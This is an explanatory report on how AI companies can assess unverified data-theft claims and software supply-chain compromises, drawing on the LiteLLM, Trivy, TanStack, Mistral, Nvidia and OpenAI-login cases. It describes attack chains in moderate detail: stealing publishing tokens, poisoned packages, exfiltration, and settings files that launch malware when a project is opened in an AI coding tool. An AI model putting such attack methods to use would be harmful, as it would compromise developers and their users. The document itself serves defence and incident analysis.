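# Handling unverified claims of data theft and software supply-chain compromise at AI companies

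## What a breach claim is and what may lie behind it

A breach claim is a statement by someone outside a company, the claimant, that someone has stolen the company's data or broken into its systems. The claim is unverified until someone other than the claimant has checked evidence that confirms it or rules it out, and the company usually has to make decisions well before then. Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence hear such claims from criminals, researchers and the press. They also face the related problem of supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker reaches victims through software or a service they trust instead of attacking them directly.

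On 18 November 2026, a ransomware group called The Gentlemen added the chipmaker Nvidia to its leak site, a website where an extortion group names victims and threatens to publish their data. *Hacking Group Says It Breached Nvidia* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the entry showed Nvidia's logo, stock ticker and revenue, a contact address on an encrypted messaging service, and a countdown with about 238 hours left. Under the heading for the stolen data, the entry had only the word "SOON". The group posted no sample, meaning a portion of the data shown as proof, and gave no hint of what it had taken or when. *Nvidia confirms it is investigating possible third-party data breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that within five days Nvidia had confirmed it was investigating a possible third-party breach, which would be a theft from another firm that held its data.

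### Who makes breach claims

An extortion group wants payment, and only victims who believe its threat will pay. Rushing victims also helps the group get paid. When a group using the name Lapsus$ started a public countdown in September 2026, it pressured victims to decide before they could confirm how much had been stolen, according to Dataminr's *LAPSUS$ Group Returns by Challenging Federal Law Enforcement* (2026), a security firm's intelligence brief. The names on a leak site also advertise the group to its next victim. The Gentlemen have claimed attacks on more than 1,100 organisations since July 2025, and a name like Nvidia's makes that list more impressive even if Nvidia never pays. Matthews quotes Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at the news outlet Cybernews, who warned that The Gentlemen had previously exaggerated claims, named the wrong victims and reused stolen information.

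Sellers on criminal forums get the best price when their data looks new and nobody else seems to have it. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) describes a broker who offered data from BMW, Honda, Toyota and other carmakers on two forums. In March 2026, Lapsus$ tried to sell a 3-gigabyte archive that it said came from the drug company AstraZeneca, found no buyers and gave it away, the monitoring centre SANS ISC reported. The data may still have been real. Cybernews partly verified the contents, while AstraZeneca had neither confirmed nor denied the theft by 1 April, according to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026).

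Security researchers gain reputation and, if they work for a security firm, customers, so they have some reason to publish early and err toward high counts. Their warnings can still be the most useful ones a company gets. In *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026), ramimac.me's unofficial transcript of a press conference, police explain that the Australian and American investigations of TeamPCP, the hacking group behind many of the package attacks of 2026, began in April with information from several security firms.

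Journalists gain readers by reporting a breach claim, and gain more if they report it first. They are often repeating someone else's claim, so three articles about one leak-site entry still have only one source between them.

### Five explanations

Behind any claim there may be one of these:

1. **A new theft from the company.** In March 2026 an intruder copied data out of a cloud account belonging to the European Commission, as CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, confirmed.
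2. **A theft from a supplier.** The hacking group Icarus broke into Klue, whose software other companies use; a claim against one of those companies could be true although nobody had touched its own network.
3. **A theft from users' own devices.** A seller might offer thousands of working logins to a chatbot, every one of them copied from some user's laptop by an infostealer, which is malware that collects saved passwords and login sessions.
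4. **Old data offered again.** Nazarovas's complaint that The Gentlemen reuse stolen information describes this practice.
5. **An invention.** The Nvidia entry was so empty that a group with no data at all could have posted the same page.

It is very hard to prove that a breach claim was invented, because the company would have to show that none of its data had left any system holding it, including its suppliers' systems. In Nvidia's case, Nazarovas thought misattributed data or a small and fairly inconsequential breach was more likely than an invented claim.

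Many claims are also only partly true. The data is real, but the claimant is wrong or lying about its source, age or quantity. In June 2026, Collins (2026) reported in *Unnamed hackers steal stolen data from Icarus hackers* that a second group had stolen the Klue data from Icarus. That group held genuine files but had never been inside Klue, so it could have shown a convincing sample while knowing nothing useful about how the original theft happened. A list of real customers may also be several years old and contain passwords that nobody uses any more.

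Claims about the size of a theft can mislead even when they are true. The extortion group ShinyHunters, which published the European Commission's data, advertised dumps of mail servers, databases, contracts and confidential documents. CERT-EU measured the dataset at 91.7 gigabytes compressed and 340 uncompressed, so a claimant could honestly quote either figure. The dataset contained at least 51,992 files of outgoing email, but these came to only 2.22 gigabytes, and most were automated notifications with little or no content. A minority were bounce-back messages, which may include what members of the public had originally written. The claim understated the damage in one respect, because the account also hosted websites for other EU bodies, and data from at least 29 of them may have been taken too.

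A claim of data theft can be partly true, so one false detail or one genuine record is not enough to show whether the rest of the claim is true.

### What an AI company has to lose

User data is the most familiar target, and the users bear most of the harm. At a chatbot company, it includes conversations in which people have discussed their health or their employer. Other AI firms hold identity documents, which are hard to replace, and videos of people's faces, which people can't change as they would a stolen password. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes from Mercor, an AI recruiting startup, and according to Hartman three of those terabytes were video interviews and identity documents such as passports.

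A credential is a password, key or token that gives access to a system. Its loss harms the account's owner first, then everyone whose data the account can reach. AI has added a new way to profit from stolen credentials. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, gives the industry term "LLMjacking" for running AI services on someone else's account and leaving the victim with the bill. In October 2026, attackers poisoned LiteLLM, a popular tool for connecting software to language models. Within about four and a half hours of uploading the malicious version, they were testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models each one could run.

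Source code is the text of a company's programs. Its theft hurts the company because competitors can read how the product works. It may also hurt customers, because attackers can search the code for weaknesses. Programmers sometimes leave credentials in code, and the thief then gets those too.

Training data is the text, images and human judgements from which a model learns. Someone who steals it can see what the developer thought worth paying for. The people who appear in the data lose privacy, and those who produced or licensed it may lose control of their work.

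Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run it. If they are stolen, the developer loses exclusive use of something very expensive. The public may be harmed more, since a thief can run a capable model without the developer's monitoring and train it further to remove its refusals.

Credentials are the only item here that a company can make worthless after the theft, unlike a passport scan or a set of weights. It does this by rotating them, which means issuing a new key and switching off the old one.

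### How poisoned software gets in

Developers rarely write software entirely from scratch. To connect a program to several language models, for example, a developer will install a ready-made component, called a package, such as LiteLLM. Packages come from public stores called package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package that a program needs in order to work is one of its dependencies. Dependencies have their own dependencies, so a single installation can bring in dozens of components by people the developer has never heard of.

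Most companies assemble their software with an automated build system, called a CI/CD pipeline (continuous integration and continuous delivery). Each time a programmer changes the code, the system fetches the dependencies, builds the program and tests it. In many companies it then publishes the result with nobody watching. To do this, the system needs keys to the company's cloud accounts and tokens that let it release new versions under the company's name. A malicious package running inside the build system can therefore reach some of the company's most valuable credentials. Security tools run there too. The programs that TeamPCP poisoned in March 2026 included Trivy, which companies use to scan their own software for weaknesses, and the European Commission received the poisoned version through its normal updates.

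Code signing is a partial remedy. The publisher uses a secret key to attach a mathematical mark to a file. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the mark came from the secret key and that nobody has altered the file since. The check does not show what the file does. If an attacker takes over the system that builds and signs releases, the malicious version will be properly signed. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, lists this among the techniques TeamPCP has used.

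### Two problems that start from opposite ends

A breach claim begins as an assertion without evidence. With a supply-chain compromise, the attack itself is well established, often within hours, but nobody knows how far it went. The LiteLLM attack of October 2026 is typical. Martin reports that the malicious version stayed on PyPI for about two hours and that the security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Five days after the attack, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. A company that installed the package during those two hours, the exposure window, knew that an attacker could have stolen data from it, but not yet whether one had. LiteLLM advised such companies to treat every credential the machine could reach as compromised.

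Some compromises never lead to a claim. Hartman notes that no extortionist had named ownCloud, a maker of file-sharing software, when it disclosed that the Trivy attack had reached its build systems but had not affected customer data.

In other cases, stolen credentials lead to an extortion demand or a leak. The European Commission's case is the best documented because CERT-EU published the dates. On 19 March 2026, an attacker obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account through the poisoned copy of Trivy, used it to look for more secrets, and attached a new key to an existing user to avoid detection. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts on the 24th and shut off the keys the next day. On the 28th, nine days after the key was stolen, ShinyHunters published the data on its leak site.

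CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the breach began with the Trivy attack. The evidence is circumstantial but good: the dates match, the attacker went after the kind of credential that the Trivy malware collected, and the Commission was running a poisoned version of Trivy at the time. According to Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026), however, it was unknown whether TeamPCP had handed its access to ShinyHunters or whether ShinyHunters had joined only for the extortion. The group claiming a breach may therefore not be the one that stole the data. Mercor also traced its breach to poisoned software, in its case LiteLLM, while the claim came from Lapsus$.

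The interval can be much longer than nine days. The FBI's July warning, *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026), advises companies to treat stolen data and credentials as a persistent risk because affiliated criminals are likely to use them long after the first attack. An unexplained claim in the autumn may have started with a package someone installed in the spring.

### TeamPCP, Lapsus$ and the arrests in Australia

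TeamPCP appeared in late 2025 and has since planted malicious code in hundreds of open-source tools and extorted victims. It automated part of this work with a worm named Shai-Hulud, which used developers' stolen credentials to poison the packages they maintained. Austin Larsen, a Google analyst quoted by Krebs, calls TeamPCP "a peer community of individually-skilled actors" and says it has no single operator. Its membership is also loose. After the worm's code appeared online in May 2026, TeamPCP offered $1,000 in cryptocurrency to whoever could carry out the largest attack with it, and scored entrants by the number of downloads of the packages they had compromised.

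The name Lapsus$ is older and even less useful to a victim trying to identify who is writing. The original group has been active since at least 2021, and its victims included Microsoft, Samsung and Nvidia, according to Teiss' *LAPSUS$ claims major data theft from pharma giant AstraZeneca*. Police in Oxford arrested a 16-year-old whom Teiss describes as its mastermind. More than one group of hackers now uses the name, and Dataminr advises against assuming that they are the same people. Its analysts do see a working relationship with TeamPCP, whose break-ins have supplied victims for extortion under the Lapsus$ name.

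On 26 August 2026 police searched premises in Perth, and overnight the Australian Federal Police (AFP) charged two men, aged 21 and 23. *Australian police arrest two men accused of widespread open-source software hacking* (Vicens, 2026) reports that they face 14 charges between them. In a statement quoted in *Australian Police Charge Two Over TeamPCP Credential Theft* (Paganini, 2026), the AFP alleged that a "sophisticated cybercrime syndicate" wrote malicious open-source code to steal from thousands of businesses around the world. At the press conference the AFP put the scale at more than 1,000 organisations potentially compromised, more than half a million credentials stolen and at least 300 gigabytes of data copied, with repair costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. An FBI representative called one of the men the group's alleged leader, but when asked to confirm this, the AFP said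 only that both were alleged members.

No court has tested these allegations, and the counts of victims differ. Krebs reports that the security firm CloudSEK found the March attack on LiteLLM alone had harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. The police figure may be a cautious minimum, because officers had not finished reading the 100 terabytes they seized from one address and expected to find more victims there. Some of those victims may hear of the theft from the police before any claimant contacts them.

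## How a poisoned software package leads to stolen data

An attacker has to complete eight steps to steal a company's data through a poisoned package. Stealing a publishing credential and releasing the malicious version happen at the project that makes the package, where the companies using it have little control, but those companies can interrupt any of the later steps.

| Step | What can stop it | Evidence it leaves |
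|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a credential from a maintainer or build system | Short-lived publishing tokens; fixed versions of the tools in the build system | Build logs showing which tools ran near the credential |
| The attacker publishes a malicious version | A rule that a person must approve each release | A version in the registry with no matching release in the project's source code |
| A company installs it | A lock file, which fixes the exact contents of every dependency; a waiting period for new versions | Lock files, build logs, stored copies of packages |
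| The malicious code runs | A sandbox, which restricts what new code can do | New files and background processes |
| It collects credentials | Keeping few credentials on each machine | Often none, so the company has to list what the machine held |
| It sends them out | Letting build machines contact only approved addresses | Unfamiliar outgoing connections |
| The attacker uses them | Rotation | Cloud audit logs; alarms from decoy credentials |
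| The attacker copies data | Credentials that open only what their job requires | Logs of file access and large transfers |

A company that finds a poisoned package on one of its machines knows only that someone installed it. Five more things have to happen before its data is stolen, so the company has to find out how far the attack got.

The malicious code runs, collects credentials and sends them to the attacker automatically, so a company whose machine ran it should assume that its credentials have been stolen. The attacker must do more work to explore a victim's cloud account and choose what to copy, and an attacker with thousands of victims may never get round to most of them.

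A company can't count on much delay, however. According to Hartman, the security firm Wiz found that TeamPCP used a scanning tool to check which stolen keys still worked and began exploring victims' Amazon accounts within 24 hours. In audit logs, the checks may look like a rapid series of requests to different services. The group also gave cloud resources conspicuous names, including "massive-exfil". GitGuardian (2026), a firm that sells tools for finding leaked credentials, recommends planting decoy credentials, called honeytokens, among the real ones to set off an alarm when a thief tries them.

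### LiteLLM in March 2026

The March attack on LiteLLM, which was separate from the October one, began in late February, when an intruder stole credentials from the build system of Trivy, a security scanner published by Aqua Security. According to SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Aqua replaced the credentials on 1 March but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time, and the attacker may have seen the replacements. On 19 March, TeamPCP used the remaining access to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels on a Trivy add-on to malicious code. Build systems set to use one of those versions downloaded the malicious code instead. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) recommends identifying such tools by a fingerprint of their exact code, which an attacker can't redirect.

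LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, without specifying a version, in an environment that also held LiteLLM's publishing tokens. According to CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026), the malicious code searched for secrets and then started the genuine scan, so the job could finish as usual. On 24 March the attacker published LiteLLM 1.82.7 on PyPI, then 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. FutureSearch, the company whose engineer discovered the malware, found no matching release for either version in LiteLLM's source repository. CloudSEK notes that nobody has published the build record or the PyPI login that would tie a particular stolen token to the upload. Without those details, the route from Trivy to LiteLLM is a well-supported reconstruction.

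Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM ran its malicious code only if a program loaded the affected part of the package, so installing it does not prove that the code ran. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started in the same environment, even if no program there used LiteLLM. That file is an indicator of compromise, a sign that an attack may have reached a machine.

The startup file also had a bug that made each Python process it launched start another, until the machine crashed. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch ran into it while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor that had installed LiteLLM as a dependency. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, he opened a public warning on the project's page at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, bots flooded it with comments and someone used the compromised maintainer's account to close it.

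The malware looked for cloud keys, database passwords and the keys programs use to call OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. A company with a recording of its network traffic could therefore see that data had left, but not what the data contained. If sending failed, the malware created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the stolen data there. The FBI lists two names for these repositories, tpcp-docs and docs-tpcp. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Aqua found the malware added extra characters to the name, so a search for the exact name can miss them.

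### How long the LiteLLM packages were available

The published accounts disagree about how long the poisoned LiteLLM package was available. LiteLLM's security advisory, *Security Update* (2026), gives about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. FutureSearch gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads. PyPI reported 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours.

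PyPI's figure is the most credible. PyPI runs the registry, and it says the first user report arrived 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which fits McMahon's warning at 11:48. If the window had been 40 minutes, PyPI would have quarantined the packages before anyone reported them.

The difference can affect which installations a company's search finds. LiteLLM advises users to suspect any installation up to 16:00 UTC, which is late enough on either account. But the search scripts on the same page by default cover only build jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44. If PyPI counted from the first upload, the packages stayed available until about 13:11. A company that changed only the date in the script could have missed nearly half an hour of possible installations.

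Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because one company's build system may download the same package many times a day and some copies never run. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were set to take the newest version automatically. Users who had set their systems to install a specific older version were safe, as were those running LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with its dependencies locked to specific versions. Many others received LiteLLM through another package. FutureSearch found that 88 per cent of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions.

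PyPI also recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that blocks any version published in, say, the last three days. It would have kept both malicious versions out, but it also delays urgent security fixes unless someone makes an exception for them.

### What the count of 2,500 organisations measures

In August 2026, two security firms published counts based on data the attackers had collected. CloudSEK listed more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines as potentially exposed. Hudson Rock, whose analysis appears in InfoStealers' *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026), examined a 153-gigabyte archive of 433,909 files and traced 118,829 records captured from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. Like Krebs, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* described the organisations as victims of credential theft through LiteLLM.

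CloudSEK told The Hacker News that the 434,000 figure counts captured files and transmissions, not pipelines, and that one file corresponds roughly to one run of a build job. A busy build system can produce thousands of runs. CloudSEK's list includes 5,642 runs from the telecoms company Orange alone.

SOCRadar analysed 2,188 organisations' records and found that 2,085 of them (95 per cent) had data collected before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared. The earliest record dates from 19 March, eighteen minutes after TeamPCP built the poisoned version of Trivy, so GitGuardian's description of the haul as the product of "one 40-minute window" can't be right. Only 103 organisations first appear on 24 March, although some of the others may also have installed LiteLLM. Most of the data collection measured in the August figures came from Trivy, and the figures do not show how many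 organisations LiteLLM exposed.

It is harder to tell whether CloudSEK's figures measure exposure or theft. The firm calls them "reconstructed exposure" and warns against reading them as proof that every listed company was compromised. That seems too cautious for many entries, because the firm also says the material consists of files the attackers captured. If a file is genuine and came from the company named, then data did leave one of that company's build machines.

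The stolen data did not always include a credential. Volkswagen, for example, has 2,242 runs in the list but no secrets. Large counts can also be misleading, since one entry's 3,459 secrets came from only six files. SOCRadar found Amazon cloud keys from 321 organisations and OpenAI keys from 157. The most common type, found at 1,001 organisations, was a kind of login token that often expires quickly.

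CloudSEK's "high confidence" label refers only to how sure the firm is about whose machine a file came from, which can be hard to determine. Hudson Rock describes a file that contained an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM but came from the systems of its subsidiary AdsWizz, so a warning sent to that address would have reached the wrong security team. Many other files contain passwords and keys but nothing to identify their owner, so a company can have lost credentials without appearing on the list.

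None of this measures how many companies lost data afterwards. The Hacker News names three organisations with confirmed harm further down the chain: the European Commission, Mercor, and the security firm Checkmarx, which said that intruders had used credentials from the Trivy attack to enter its code repositories. Other organisations were probably harmed too but have not noticed or have not said so. TechRadar reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the stolen keys and found them still valid nearly five months after the attack, although the organisation concerned insisted that it had replaced them. SOCRadar has seen a broker offering more than 150 gigabytes of the campaign's data on Telegram, so the same files may appear in later breach claims.

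Attackers probably copied files from build machines at more than 2,000 organisations, and many of those files probably contained credentials. A company on the list should find out which of its files are in the collection, because it cannot tell from its name alone which credentials to rotate.

### Mini Shai-Hulud and TanStack

Mini Shai-Hulud was a campaign of self-spreading attacks on package registries. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, the security firm Socket dates its start to 29 April 2026 and suspects TeamPCP is behind it. On 11 May the campaign reached TanStack, a family of free components for building websites, and the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) counted 404 malicious versions across the whole wave, affecting more than 170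 npm packages and two PyPI packages.

traeai's *Postmortem*, a repost of the account by TanStack's Tanner Linsley, explains how the attacker published packages without needing a maintainer's password. The attacker proposed a change to the project's code from outside, and an automated check ran the proposed code before anyone had reviewed it. That code left malicious files in a storage area that the release system also used. The attacker then withdrew the proposal. Almost eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started a release. The release system loaded the stored files, and the malware took a publishing token from the machine's memory and uploaded the packages itself.

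PyPI recommends short-lived tokens because a thief can't keep them for later use. They did not help TanStack, because the malware used the token immediately. But the attack left a clear trace, since new versions appeared on npm even though the project's tests had failed and the official publishing step had never run.

TanStack had no alarm for this and learned of the attack from an outside researcher about half an hour after the first malicious packages appeared. Its maintainers could not delete most of the malicious versions from npm because other packages depended on them. They could only mark the versions as deprecated and wait for npm's staff to remove them.

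The malware spread through its victims' own packages, as Shai-Hulud worms do. It sent stolen credentials through Session, an encrypted messaging network, so a company searching its logs for a server run by the attacker could have missed the theft. SafeDep also found code that planted settings files in victims' source repositories. A colleague who opened such a project in the editor VS Code or the AI coding tool Claude Code would start the malware without installing anything, so a company can't rule out an infection just by checking for the listed packages.

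### Why valid provenance attestations did not expose the attack

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source repository and build system produced a package. The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations. Kurmi (2026), writing for StepSecurity, the firm that detected the attack, described them as meeting Build Level 3 of SLSA, a security standard for build systems. SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard, replied that the signatures were genuine but the build platform did not meet Level 3. That level requires builds to be isolated so that one cannot influence another, and at TanStack an outsider's test run had tampered with a release.

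Better isolation might have prevented the attack, but checking the attestations more carefully would not have exposed it, because they correctly recorded that the packages came from TanStack's release system. An attestation, like a code signature, stays valid even when an attacker has taken over the release system.

Attestations are more useful against an attack like the one on LiteLLM, where someone uploaded the package directly with a stolen token. If LiteLLM had been publishing with attestations, their absence from version 1.82.7 would have been a warning. PyPI reports that the project has since adopted a publishing method that supports them. A company should take a missing attestation seriously when a project normally provides one, but it shouldn't clear a suspicious package just because its attestation is valid.

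npm has since added a different safeguard. With staged publishing, available since May 2026, a new version waits until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, according to the company blog getcommit.dev. This would probably have stopped the TanStack attack, because the maintainers would have faced 84 unexpected versions from two failed release runs. It is weaker against a single malicious version that arrives when the maintainer is expecting a release.

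### The poisoned Mistral packages

The same campaign poisoned the software development kits (SDKs) of Mistral, a French AI company. Developers use these packages to access Mistral's models from their own programs. Mistral (2026) found that the attack involved one developer's device and did not affect its infrastructure. The malicious versions were available for roughly three hours on each registry, starting late on 11 May on npm and soon after midnight UTC on PyPI.

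None of the nine malicious npm versions, spread over three packages, could run its malicious code. SafeDep found that the program meant to start the malware looked for a file called tanstack_runner.js, but the file in the package had another name. The attacker had apparently reused the TanStack version without correcting the filename.

The PyPI version, 2.4.6, did work, but only on Linux and only when a program imported (loaded) the package. It then downloaded a second program that searched for credentials in the background. SafeDep could not obtain a copy of 2.4.6 before PyPI removed it, but found the same Linux restriction in guardrails-ai, another package the attacker poisoned in the same campaign.

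The attack stopped there for a company that had installed one of the npm versions, because the code could not run. It also stopped there if version 2.4.6 was installed on a Mac, or on a Linux server where no program had imported it. Mistral still advised users to remove the npm packages, and to search lock files and stored copies as well as running machines.

If a program had imported version 2.4.6 on a Linux server, the company had to look for the downloaded file, /tmp/transformers.pyz, and for connections to the attacker's address. A missing file would prove little, because many Linux systems empty /tmp when they restart. The company had to treat every credential on the server as stolen, then check its cloud audit logs to see whether anyone had used them.

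## Testing a claim from the evidence the claimant offers

Analysts at security firms and news outlets often test a breach claim before the company finishes searching its systems. They can't see the company's logs, but they can examine what the claimant has published and compare it with data that criminals have already leaked or sold. These methods work for user records and internal documents, but source code and model weights need different tests.

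### What an outside analyst can check

An analyst can check the claimant's record immediately. Claims from a group that has often lied deserve less belief. A claimant with no record is harder to judge, but obscurity is weak evidence of bluffing. TechTarget's *Nvidia confirms breach, proprietary data leaked online* (2022) reports that Nvidia confirmed some claims by a "little-known ransomware gang" that had attacked it that February.

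A good sample of the data can outweigh a claimant's poor track record, and without one the analyst has little evidence beyond the claimant's word. The analyst can then check whether the sample's fields fit the alleged source. A company's user database normally holds account numbers, sign-up dates and password hashes (scrambled versions of the passwords). Infostealer malware copies readable passwords from the browser, along with the web address each one belongs to. A list of web addresses, usernames and readable passwords therefore probably came from users' devices. This is good evidence but not proof, because thieves can sometimes work out passwords from their hashes.

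Dates also help, because a sample can't have been copied before its newest record was created. If a claimant reports a break-in last week but the newest of several thousand sample records is two years old, the rest of the data is probably old too.

Details already known from other sources can show that internal files are genuine. In May 2026 someone offered internal data from the ransomware group The Gentlemen for $10,000 and posted proof files, which Check Point Research analysed in *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026). One file listed the accounts on the group's server, including zeta88, the name behind one of the first forum posts advertising the group's ransomware in September 2025. The group's administrator had also acknowledged the leak, so this claim was unusually easy to settle.

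Even genuine records may not come from the source the claimant names. In May 2026 ShinyHunters offered user data from GeForce NOW, Nvidia's game-streaming service. PC Gamer's *The same group that tried to ransom Rockstar over GTA 6* quotes the group as saying it had "pulled their entire database straight from the backend". Nvidia replied that the problem was limited to systems run by a partner in Armenia. Ferris (2026), in *NVIDIA Probes Gentlemen Ransomware Leak-Site Claim*, lists the leaked data as names, email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and usernames, all belonging to Armenian users. A worldwide service's full database would include users from many countries, so an analyst with a large enough sample could have noticed the mismatch without Nvidia's help.

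The analyst then searches for the same records in older leaks and infostealer collections. For Nvidia, the 2022 theft is an obvious place to start. Have I Been Pwned's *NVIDIA Data Breach*, an entry in a public catalogue of leaks, lists more than 70,000 employee email addresses with password hashes, many of which hackers have since cracked. Anyone offering a "new" list of Nvidia staff passwords may be selling those. Stolen company files also resurface, as Mistral's code did in September 2026. A match shows that the claimant is not the only one with the data, but finding no match is weaker evidence that the data is new, because many stolen collections circulate privately.

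Simple arithmetic is often enough to test the stated size. A line with a web address, an email address and a password is perhaps 80 characters long, so 20 million lines would take up about 1.6 gigabytes. A seller who quotes 500 gigabytes for such a list is either selling something else or has made up the figure. Even a plausible total is unverified until someone has seen the files. Check Point Research obtained 44.4 megabytes of The Gentlemen's data, while the seller's screenshot showed 16.22 gigabytes. The analysts had good reason to think the data they obtained was genuine, but it was less than 0.3 per cent of the total shown.

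### The offer of 20 million OpenAI logins

On 6 February 2025 a user called emirking claimed on BreachForums, a criminal forum, to have more than 20 million access codes for OpenAI accounts. The post was in Russian that looked machine-translated. KELA's *No, OpenAI Wasn’t Breached* (2025), an analysis by a firm that monitors criminal markets, found that emirking had joined the forum less than a month earlier and had written only one other post. That left little history to judge him by, but he had provided a sample of 30 logins.

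KELA searched its collection of more than a billion records that infostealers have taken from people's devices and found all 30 logins. It then checked which malware had infected the machine behind each login, when the infection happened, and where criminals had shared or sold the data.

The 30 logins came from 14 different sources, some paid channels on Telegram and others open to anyone. The infections ran from October 2023 to July 2024, and most fell between January and April 2024. Five malware families accounted for 26 of them. KELA also checked 28 email addresses from the sample and found that 23 were registered with other services, so most probably belonged to real people.

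KELA concluded from this that most of the logins on offer were unrelated to a breach of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also looked into the claim. It told reporters that it had seen no evidence connecting the claim to any compromise of its systems, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Finds No Evidence of Breach*.

### How much thirty matches can prove

All 30 sample logins matched KELA's collection, but emirking claimed to have 20 million. Suppose first that he had picked the 30 at random, and that a share *p* of the 20 million came from somewhere outside KELA's collection, such as OpenAI's own database. The chance that one login would match is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that all 30 would match is (1 − *p*)³⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 9.5 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, then, up to 9.5 per cent of the logins, or 1.9 million accounts, could still have come from elsewhere.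 To lower that limit to 1 per cent, KELA would have needed 299 random logins, all of them matching.

The seller chose the sample, so it was not random, and the calculation can't put a real limit on how many logins came from elsewhere. In principle, emirking could have shown 30 infostealer logins while holding a million records from OpenAI.

Holding back records that nobody else could offer would have been an odd way to sell them, though. Emirking had announced access to an enormous number of OpenAI accounts, so he had good reason to show a few such records if he had them. He might have wanted to stop people from using them for free, but he could have done that by hiding part of each password. His choice of sample therefore weakens the statistics, but it also makes it less likely that he had anything better.

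Coincidence can't explain the matches either. A record stolen from OpenAI itself could also appear in KELA's collection if the user happened to have an infected laptop. But even if KELA held the logins of one in ten OpenAI users, the chance that 30 randomly chosen users would all be in its collection would be one in 10³⁰.

Other details point the same way:

- All 30 entries contained the address of OpenAI's login page. An infostealer records that address with each password, whereas OpenAI would have no reason to repeat it in every row of its own user database.
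- At least one of the passwords, "Chatgpt999", was in readable form.
- A single theft from OpenAI would not normally leave its records scattered over 14 sources and several families of malware.
- In his only other post, emirking had offered 50,000 infostealer logs.

The figure of 20 million fits the evidence less well. If the sample was random, KELA's collection should have contained at least 90.5 per cent of the logins, or about 18 million, but KELA reports collecting a little over 3 million compromised accounts of OpenAI users in 2024. It may hold more from 2023, and the same account can appear many times in a seller's list. Still, emirking probably had far fewer than 20 million distinct accounts, though KELA does not draw this conclusion.

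So emirking was very likely offering infostealer logs and exaggerating how many he had. The evidence can't rule out some other breach at OpenAI, since a sample only shows where that sample came from. KELA's title flatly denies a breach, which goes further than its finding about "the majority" of the logins. The people in the sample were still victims of theft, and their passwords may well have worked.

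### Two claims against Nvidia

Analysts could do almost none of this with The Gentlemen's empty listing of Nvidia, so they could examine only the group's record. Nazarovas, the researcher who criticised that record, advised people to "verify data samples", according to Matthews. Nazarovas also pointed out that the group had not said which part of Nvidia's business it had supposedly entered, so nobody could estimate the damage.

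The group's leaked chats show that it carries out real attacks. Check Point Research found screenshots of a negotiation in which a victim paid $190,000 after an opening demand of $250,000. The chats also show one way stolen data can lead to claims against several companies. The group stole files from a British software consultancy and used them to attack a company in Turkey. It then offered the Turkish company proof that the intrusion had come through the consultancy, and encouraged it to consider suing the consultancy. The Gentlemen could therefore have taken genuine material about a company from somebody else.

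Nvidia's reply was compatible with that. A spokesperson said the company had "found no indication that NVIDIA systems or networks were affected" but was looking into an incident at a service provider (Velasco, 2026, *Hackers Give NVIDIA Until November 28 As Ransomware Gang Threatens Data Leak*). Nvidia did not say that The Gentlemen had caused that incident. An investigation at a supplier makes the claim somewhat more believable, but large companies have many suppliers, and one of them may well be investigating something at any given time.

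The countdown ended on 28 November, and Ferris had expected the group to publish a sample by then if it had one. It is unclear what happened that day. On 6 December, Faisal (2026) still called The Gentlemen's claim unconfirmed in *Ransomware Group Claims It Stole 650 GB of Nvidia Data* and mentioned no published files. An article about thefts from Nvidia would probably have mentioned a large release of genuine Nvidia documents. A missed deadline would not prove that the group had been bluffing, because groups also extend deadlines to keep negotiating and usually take down the entries of victims who pay.

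By then a second group, INC Ransom, had posted material that analysts could examine. On 3 December it said it had taken about 650 gigabytes from Nvidia, covering projects from 2019 to 2026. EconoTimes' *INC Ransom Claims 650 GB of Files Came From Nvidia* (2026) reports that the group posted 25 images, along with phone numbers it said belonged to more than a dozen Nvidia staff. The group gave Nvidia 21 days, until about Christmas Eve.

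According to Faisal, the Cybernews researcher Rasa Jurgutytė examined the samples and found data-centre configurations, component comparisons and references to Ingrasys, an Nvidia supplier. Some pages reportedly had an "NVIDIA Confidential" watermark. If the pages are genuine, the watermark shows that Nvidia wrote them, but they could have been taken from a supplier, because companies mark documents this way partly so that they can share them with suppliers.

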